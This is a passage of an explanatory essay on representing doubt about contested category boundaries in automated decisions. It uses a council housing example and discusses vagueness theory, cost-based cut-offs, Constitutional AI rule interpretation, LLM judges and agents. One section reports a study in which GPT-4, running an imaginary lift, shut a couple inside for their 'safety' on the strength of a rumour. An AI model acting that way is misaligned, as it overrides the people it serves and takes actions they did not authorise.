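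Developers decide which changes the software may suggest when they define the set A(x). If they include too many changes, the software may suggest that an applicant get divorced. If they exclude everything that is hard to change, it may show no options to a poor applicant who would have moved house to get a loan. Developers can ask applicants which changes they would consider, and should leave out protected traits altogether.

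Recourse also assumes that there will be another decision. A refused borrower can reapply, and transplant officials could at least backdate the waiting time that Black patients had lost. A man detained before trial may learn how to lower his score, but he will not get back the months he spent in jail. In Gaza, Lavender's possible features included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. The people it scored did not know their scores, militants could have followed advice to leave the group as easily as civilians, and a person killed in an air strike cannot appeal. When the harm cannot be undone, the organisation has to test the facts, the category and the rule before it acts, and someone other than the person affected has to raise the objections.

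## How a model can represent doubt about a category's boundary

A score of 0.5 may mean that a system lacks facts about a person, that people disagree about where the category ends, or that nobody is sure who has the authority to decide. The remedies are, respectively, more facts, a choice of definition, and a ruling on authority, and a reader can't tell from a single probability which one a case needs.

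### Two people who score 0.5

Suppose the council from the housing example now has three definitions of "homeless" to consider. Its own rule from 2019 covers people who sleep outdoors or in a shelter. County guidance from 2023 adds people staying temporarily with friends or relatives. A national statute from 2026 covers everyone without a settled home of their own, which includes everyone the county guidance covers and other people too.

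Adam's file has two conflicting entries. His landlord reported that he renewed his tenancy last month, but a shelter recorded him as a resident. He is homeless under all three definitions if the shelter is right and under none if the landlord is right. The model assigns a probability of 0.5 that he is homeless under each definition.

Bea sleeps in her cousin's spare room. She almost certainly has no settled home of her own, so she scores 0.95 under the statute. Her file does not show whether the arrangement is temporary, so she scores 0.50 under the county's guidance. There is a small chance that she has since moved to a shelter, so she scores 0.05 under the council's rule.

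Adam and Bea both average 0.5. A call to the shelter would move Adam's average to 0 or 1. If the council called Bea and learned that she is still at her cousin's and has to leave by summer, she would score 1 under the statute and the guidance, but 0 under the council's rule. Her average would then be 0.67, and no further fact about her would change it.

The council can calculate how much of its doubt about each person comes from the boundary. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for both Adam and Bea. This total is the average of p(1 − p) across the definitions plus the variance of p between them, and the second part is the doubt about the boundary. For Adam the two parts are 0.25 and 0. For Bea they are 0.115 and 0.135, so slightly more than half of the doubt about her comes from the boundary.

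Doubt about authority is another separate kind of doubt. The council's lawyers may understand all three definitions perfectly and still disagree about whether the statute governs a scheme that the council funds with its own money. A court could settle that question, but for other categories, such as race, some people deny that any official should have the final say.

The table gives five ways to report the two cases.

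| What the system reports | Adam | Bea |
|---|---|---|
| Average, with equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Range | 0.5 to 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.95 |
| Verdict only where all definitions agree | Homeless 50%, not homeless 50%, depends on definition 0% | Homeless 5%, not homeless 5%, depends on definition 90% |
| Separate labelled answers | 0.5 under all three | Council 2019: 0.05; county 2023: 0.50; statute 2026: 0.95 |
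| Abstention, with a reason | No answer: records conflict | No answer: definitions conflict |

### Averaging over definitions

The average comes from this formula:

P(y|x) = Σ P(d) P(y|x,d)

Here x is the person's recorded features, y is whether the person belongs to the category, and d is one of the definitions. P(y|x,d) is the score under definition d, and P(d) is that definition's weight.

Averaging over definitions works well when one definition certainly applied but the system does not know which. If 70% of an office's undated files are older than a rule change, 0.7 is a sensible weight for the old rule, and finding a file's date would change that weight to 0 or 1. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* uses the same arithmetic for the word "tall". With a fixed threshold, the classification switches from not tall to tall at a single height. If the threshold is uncertain,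 with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm, the probability that a man is tall rises smoothly with his height, from 16% at 175 cm to 84% at 185 cm.

It is much less clear what the weights would measure in Bea's case. They could be the chance that a court will apply each definition, the share of residents who support it, or somebody's opinion of its merits. Adam scores 0.5 whatever the weights are, but Bea's score depends heavily on them. If the council's rule gets a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, she scores 0.185. If the statute gets the 0.8 instead, she scores 0.815. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides whether Bea falls above or below the 0.6 cut-off, and the final score doesn't show that anyone made this choice.

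The council also cannot check the average against outcomes. Among 100 people like Adam, about 50 will turn out to be homeless. Among 100 people like Bea, the number is about 50 under the county's guidance but about 5 or 95 under the other two definitions, so a forecast of 0.5 is well calibrated under the guidance and far off under the others.

### Hidden boundaries and undecided ones

Epistemicism, whose best-known defender is Timothy Williamson, is the view that every vague category has an exact boundary. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, explains that on this view distinctions such as red and not red are "completely sharp", and vagueness is ignorance of where they lie. If epistemicism is right, each person stops being a child on a particular day, though nobody can find out which.

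According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, Williamson explains our ignorance of the threshold by what he calls a margin for error. Someone can know that a girl is a child today, and not just be right by luck, only if she will still be a child tomorrow. So on the last day of her childhood, nobody can know that she is still a child. An epistemicist also has a reason to give each possible threshold day some small probability, because someone who bet against every day would be certain to lose one of the bets. Those probabilities can serve as P(d), and averaging over them makes sense.

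Many philosophers find this hard to believe. Hartry Field thinks no rational person could worry about having become old a moment ago. Stephen Schiffer argues that the usual rules of probability fail for vague terms. Say Ned is a borderline case of both "old" and "bald", with a score of 0.5 for each. If the two are independent, ordinary probability gives 0.25 for "old and bald", but Schiffer thinks the score should stay at 0.5. If he is right, software that multiplies scores for several vague categories will give too low a combined score to people who are borderline in all of them. One difficulty for his approach is that adding a precise condition, such as having an even number of hairs, should lower the score.

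Even an epistemicist should treat Bea's case differently. The council will vote in March on whether to adopt the statute's definition for its own scheme. An analyst might put the chance of adoption at 60%, which would help the council decide how many caseworkers to hire. But that forecast does not make Bea 60% homeless in February, because the council's boundary does not exist yet. The councillors are arguing about who ought to get help, not about where a boundary already lies. Evidence about the current meaning of "homeless" would settle their argument only if they had agreed to follow that meaning.

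### Ranges and sets of probabilities

A system can avoid choosing weights by reporting the lowest and highest scores. This suits cases where nobody can defend one set of weights over another, and the council can see immediately that Bea's case differs from Adam's.

The range can be too wide to help. A caseworker who learns that Bea's score lies somewhere between 0.05 and 0.95 knows little more than before. A single unusual definition can also widen the range. If a pressure group proposes to count anyone who rents as homeless, and the system includes that proposal, nearly every tenant in the city gets a range from about 0 to about 1. Someone therefore has to decide which definitions to allow, and people can dispute that decision too, although it requires less precision than setting exact weights.

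Reporting all three scores (0.05, 0.50 and 0.95) with their definitions is usually better than reporting a range of 0.05 to 0.95. The range could also come from a model trained on too few examples of people like Bea, in which case more training data would narrow it. A precise score for each definition rules out that explanation.

### Verdicts that hold under every definition

In supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness, a statement is true if it is true under every admissible way of making its terms precise, false if it is false under every one, and otherwise neither. If the council applied this theory to its files, Adam would be homeless or not depending on a fact the council can look up, and the statement "Bea is homeless" would be neither true nor false.

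List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, compare this with other ways of combining conflicting definitions. Majority voting can produce contradictions. Suppose three policies decide who gets priority housing. The first counts Bea as homeless and vulnerable, the second as homeless only, and the third as vulnerable only. Two of the three count her as homeless and two count her as vulnerable, but only one counts her as both. By majority vote, she is homeless and she is vulnerable, but she is not both.

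List and colleagues prove that supervaluationism is the only method that meets five conditions. The method must work whatever the definitions imply, and it must accept everything that follows logically from its own verdicts. If the definitions agree on everything, it must keep their answers. Its verdict on each statement must depend only on how the definitions treat that statement, and every definition must be able to make a difference. If the method must also make every statement true or false, no method qualifies. Dropping the last of the five conditions then leaves only methods in which a single definition decides everything. This matches epistemicism, the view that one boundary is correct even if nobody knows which.

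The theorem matters to developers because a system that always answers yes or no, judges each statement separately and never contradicts itself is following one definition, whether or not anyone chose it. Exceptions occur when the definitions differ only in how far they extend along a single scale, as the council's three do. Majority voting is then consistent and always gives the same answer as the middle definition, which here is the county's guidance. When several disputed categories interact, as "homeless" and "vulnerable" do, there is no reason to expect the definitions to line up on a single scale.

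Philosophers object that supervaluationism makes "the king is bald or not bald" true even when neither half is true. It also has the practical drawback of giving no verdict where people most want one. In the 19th century, a New York fish oil inspector demanded $75 from a fisherman for inspecting three casks of whale oil. If "fish" can mean either any sea creature or what zoologists mean by it, then under supervaluationism "whale oil is fish oil" is neither true nor false. The court still had to decide whether the fisherman owed the money, and it followed the everyday meaning and ruled for the inspector.

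### Separate answers, or no answer

A system can also give one answer for each definition, along with the authority behind it and the date. This is the best option if several definitions are valid at once for different purposes, as with the legal meanings of "woman". It also still works when a definition changes, because the council can add a new answer without deleting the old ones.

When a term has several legitimate readings, language models tend to settle on one without the human argument that would normally precede the choice. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls this "ambiguity collapse". One of the paper's examples is an American insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT, which answered that it did, though other prompts produced the opposite answer. A judge would ordinarily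 compare several definitions and publish reasons that an appeal court could reject. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that models show the candidate readings side by side, with a short reason for each. They have not tested whether this helps people make better decisions.

If a model lists several answers, the reader has to choose between them and may have no authority to do so. A caseworker could apply the statute to applicants she likes and the 2019 rule to the rest. The output should therefore state which definition currently governs the decision, or that lawyers disagree about which one does.

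Abstention is most useful if someone with authority can decide soon and the delay does little harm. Courts do something similar when they decline to rule on a question until public debate has developed further. But if nobody gets housing help until the council has classified them, refusing to classify Bea leaves her without help, just as a "no" would. Referral can also send the question to the wrong person. If the outcomes for 1,000 of 5,000 applicants depend on the choice of definition, passing their files to caseworkers means 1,000 separate guesses about a question the council could answer once.

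### Unequal harms and fixed cut-offs

The council doesn't always need to settle the boundary before it acts. Say a needless phone call costs it £10, and failing to call a homeless person costs £90. Calling is worthwhile if the probability that someone is homeless exceeds

10 ÷ (10 + 90) = 0.1

Adam scores 0.5 under every definition, so the council should call him. Bea's 0.05 under the 2019 rule is just below the line. If that rule governs, calling her costs £5 more on average than not calling. If the statute governs, not calling costs £85 more. A cautious council can compare the worst loss from each action and pick up the phone, without giving any definition a weight. (These sums treat a call to someone outside the definition as wasted. If Bea needs help anyway, the council should be asking about need and not about the label.)

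Deciding whether to offer Bea one of the city's few empty flats is harder. If a wrong offer and a missed one each cost £5,000, offering her the flat loses £4,500 on average under the 2019 rule, and withholding it loses the same amount on average under the statute. Because these losses are equal, no rule about risk can settle the decision, and the council has to choose a definition.

When one kind of mistake would do much more harm than the other, a simpler rule is to give help if any admissible definition covers a person and to inflict harm only if all of them do. An army that followed this rule would not attack a full-time bomb maker, whom the US military counts as a member of an armed group and the Red Cross counts as a civilian. The presumption of civilian status already requires such caution when the facts are in doubt, and the rule would extend it to doubt about definitions. But the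 protection depends on which definitions are admissible, so a commander who excludes the Red Cross's test can attack the bomb maker without breaking the rule.

A fixed cut-off discards this information. With a cut-off of 0.6 on the average score, Adam and Bea both become "not homeless", the same label as a homeowner who scores 0.01 under every definition. Nobody calls either of them, although a call was worth making at a probability of 0.1. If the council adopts the statute's definition in March, it could find in seconds that Bea now qualifies if it had kept her three scores, but it can't tell from her label. The council should store the scores and apply a cut-off each time it acts, with a different one for making a phone call than for offering a flat.

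### When a concept splinters

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, have a related worry about concepts that stop working in new conditions. Stuart Armstrong calls this model splintering. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which Armstrong co-wrote, describes it as a shift in features or concepts as the world changes. The paper uses the term "concept extrapolation" for the skill that would solve the problem, which is safely extending a concept defined in one context to a more general one. The episode summary for *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on the podcast AXRP, gives the example of a system that can recognise hot dogs and then meets an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread.

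Splintering happens when one old case divides into several new ones. Reproductive medicine created two new cases for "mother", a woman who only supplies the egg and a woman who only carries the child. Since each can count as a mother or not, there are four ways to extend the word, and all four fit every birth recorded before the change. With ten new cases, there would be 1,024 ways to extend it.

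Developers can check for this problem before it does damage. Suppose everyone in the council's old records either slept in a shelter and had no home of their own, or had a home and did not use shelters. Developers could train one model to rely on shelter stays and another to rely on tenancies. Both would match every old label, but they would classify Bea differently. That difference would be a good reason to ask someone before using either model on people like her.

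How useful the answer would be depends on why the system had to ask. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't fully described from preferences that are themselves underdefined. One question is enough if the council always meant to include people in Bea's position and forgot to write it down, but if councillors are split, the answer will depend on which councillor the developers ask. Franklin and colleagues argue that alignment requires concept extrapolation, which is persuasive for concepts with a widely accepted extension. For a contested category, "safely" extending the concept could mean leaving it unchanged until someone with authority has extended it.

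### How language models read ambiguous rules

Some AI companies train models on written principles, which raises the same questions about interpretation. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of rules. It also judges which of two answers follows a rule better, and those judgements help to train the next model. If the rules are ambiguous, the training depends on how the judging model interprets them.

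*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models read such rules differently. The researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and asked five openly available models whether the chatbot's replies in 1,000 real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, the five models failed to agree in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, they failed to agree in more than 85%. One required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and the other required it to clearly recognise a right to equality and fair treatment.

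Those figures may overstate disagreement because they count a conversation as disputed if a single model dissents. If each model independently made a mistake 10% of the time, the panel would not be unanimous in 41% of conversations, even where the correct answer was obvious. Many of the disputes were also probably not about hard moral questions. For example, a reply that fixes a spreadsheet formula does not clearly recognise anyone's right to equality, but whether it breaks the rule depends on whether the rule applies to spreadsheets. He and colleagues note that Constitutional AI never explicitly checks whether a rule applies.

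They tried two remedies borrowed from law. One was to tell the models how to interpret a rule, using 12 strategies based on legal principles, such as reading it narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. They then tested the five most disputed rules on 5,000 conversations, and models given no strategy disagreed the most or nearly the most. The best strategy varied by rule, and only a few strategies helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

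The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. He and colleagues gave one model the 12 strategies in turn and measured disagreement among its answers by entropy, which is 0 if all the answers match and 1 if they split evenly. Answers under the rule "Minimize overall threats to humanity" had an average entropy of 0.413. Rewording the rule as "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" cut this to 0.033. The researchers had seven people check the rewritten rules and selected versions that most of them thought had not substantially changed in meaning.

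Some of the changes still look substantial. One rule required the model to respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property, and the new version required it not to infringe them. A reply about spreadsheets clearly satisfies the new version, but it was debatable whether it satisfied the old one. The rewriting may have produced agreement largely by turning a duty to act into a ban, which is easier to apply to irrelevant conversations. This improves the rule, but it is weak evidence that the models would give the same judgment about a borderline invasion of privacy.

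Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to the aim itself, because they think He and colleagues treat disagreement as noise when it may reflect several defensible moral positions. They would be more troubled if all five models had agreed about what benefits humanity, because the agreement would hide a choice that nobody had made openly. The objection is sound for rules like that one, but the 85% figure supports it less well than they suppose, because many of those conversations may have had nothing to do with the rule. Consistency is still worth having once someone with authority has chosen a reading, because two applicants in Bea's position should get the same answer.

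### Whether models recognise borderline cases

A system must notice that a case is borderline before it can report doubt about it. Models have some of this ability for simple vague words. The *VAQUUM* dataset (2025) pairs images of objects with people's judgements of statements containing words such as "few" and "many". Models that process both images and text partly followed the human pattern, but how closely depended on how the researchers put the question. People largely agree that such cases are borderline, so we can infer little from this result about categories where each side is certain.

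Models' own ratings are an unreliable guide to their doubt. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes a test in which models rated the quality of chatbot answers ten times each, with some randomness in the sampling. At least one rating in five differed from the same model's most frequent score. The ratings were also poorly calibrated and bunched at the high end, with many ties. An operator who asks only once can't see this variation. Asking ten times reveals it but not its cause, since the ratings might vary because the model lacks facts, because the category's boundary is vague, or for no good reason. Work on hate speech published in 2026 found that models stayed just as confident when researchers gave them the wrong definition.

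The format of the question also affects how much doubt the answers can show. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares asking raters for one answer with asking for every answer they consider reasonable. If 70 of 100 raters say that a post is hateful and 30 say that it is not, the two groups may disagree, or all 100 may think that either answer is reasonable and most happened to choose "hateful". Letting raters select both answers helps distinguish these cases. The same option would let a model report that Bea's case can reasonably go either way, instead of forcing it to choose yes or no.

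Dave Willner, who has worked on content policy, describes another check, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite. A model judges each post against several paraphrases of the same policy, and posts with inconsistent verdicts go to the people who write the policy. This should catch posts whose verdict depends on how the policy is worded. It would miss bitterly disputed posts if the model has learned one side's view and applies it to every paraphrase. To find those posts, an operator would have to give the model the rival definitions and compare the verdicts.

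### Agents that carry a label through many steps

AI agents now often complete tasks with many steps, so an early classification can affect everything that follows. Suppose an agent handling the council's applications labels Bea "not homeless", then drafts her refusal, closes her file, and sends the label to the benefits office. It used her score of 0.5 only in the first step. The label now looks like an established fact, and another agent at the benefits office may rely on it.

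The agent should therefore pass on the three scores and the version of each definition, and look up the current definition again before any step that affects the applicant. If the council changes the definition on Tuesday night, an agent that checks it on Wednesday morning will not close Bea's file under the old one. This could still be unfair to someone whose file the agent closed on Tuesday morning, when the new definition would have helped them as it helped Bea. The council should set a date from which the new definition applies and have the agent reopen any cases it closed under the old definition on or after that date.

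While the definition is uncertain, the agent should prefer actions that it can undo. It can mark Bea's file as pending, or book her a room for a week, and keep her application open for the March vote. But a nominally reversible action can still do harm. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4 operated an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. Passengers had told it that a deadly virus had put the city in lockdown. When a couple asked for the lobby, GPT-4 relied on this rumour and a broad reading of "harm" to justify shutting the doors and keeping them inside for their own safety. It let them out later, but they had still lost the time they spent locked in.

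An agent also needs a rule for when to ask, since one that asks about every doubtful label will be useless. It can reasonably ask when the definitions lead to different actions and a wrong choice would lose more than the question costs. If a question takes £15 of a manager's time, the agent should call Bea without asking, because the call wastes £5 at worst. It should ask before giving away the flat, because £4,500 depends on the answer. It should also ask about Adam's £5,000 flat, but it should ask the shelter, because a manager's view of the definition wouldn't help.

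It also matters whom the agent asks about Bea. The caseworker who gave it the task can say what she would prefer, but the choice between the 2019 rule and the statute belongs to the council or a court. If the agent treats the caseworker's answer as final, it unintentionally gives her their authority.

### Old boundaries in widely used models

Millions of people may ask the same few models what a word covers, and the models' answers can become training data. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call one result interpretive lock-in. For example, a researcher has a model label posts as "toxic", other people treat the labels as correct, and later systems learn the first model's boundary even though no one has defended it.

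Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, work out when such a loop would make a whole population confident and wrong. In their mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own observations and from an AI adviser. The adviser learns from what those people believe, but each person treats its advice as independent evidence, so everyone counts their own opinion twice. With N − 1 people, the group settles on a false value if

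(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is how much the adviser trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the adviser, with 1 meaning as much as oneself. For 100 people, it is enough that both numbers are slightly above 0.1. People do tend to trust a source less when it speaks for a larger crowd, so the condition is not automatically met for a model with millions of users.

In one simulation, a small language model played 100 people and another copy of it acted as their adviser. On four political and social topics, the simulated opinions converged near one extreme. Since every participant was the same model, some of that convergence may come from the model's tendencies.

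The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations with OpenAI's models and measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were. For ideas about morality, politics and religion, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. By their main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three model updates. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures suggested a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence.

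None of this research directly concerns category boundaries. Users can write about fewer topics without agreeing on who is homeless, and the mathematical model assumes a true value that a group can miss, which a disputed boundary may not have. The double counting does apply to boundaries, however. If caseworkers see an AI model's suggestion before they label a case, and the council trains the next model on their labels, experienced staff will seem to keep confirming the old boundary.

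Software could also move a boundary too fast, because a company that updates a popular model can change how thousands of offices apply a word overnight, without a vote. To detect either problem, the council could have caseworkers label a random sample of cases without seeing the model's answers, and keep those labels separate from the rest. If those labels increasingly differ from the model's answers, either the staff's view of who is homeless has changed and the model's classifications have not, or the reverse.
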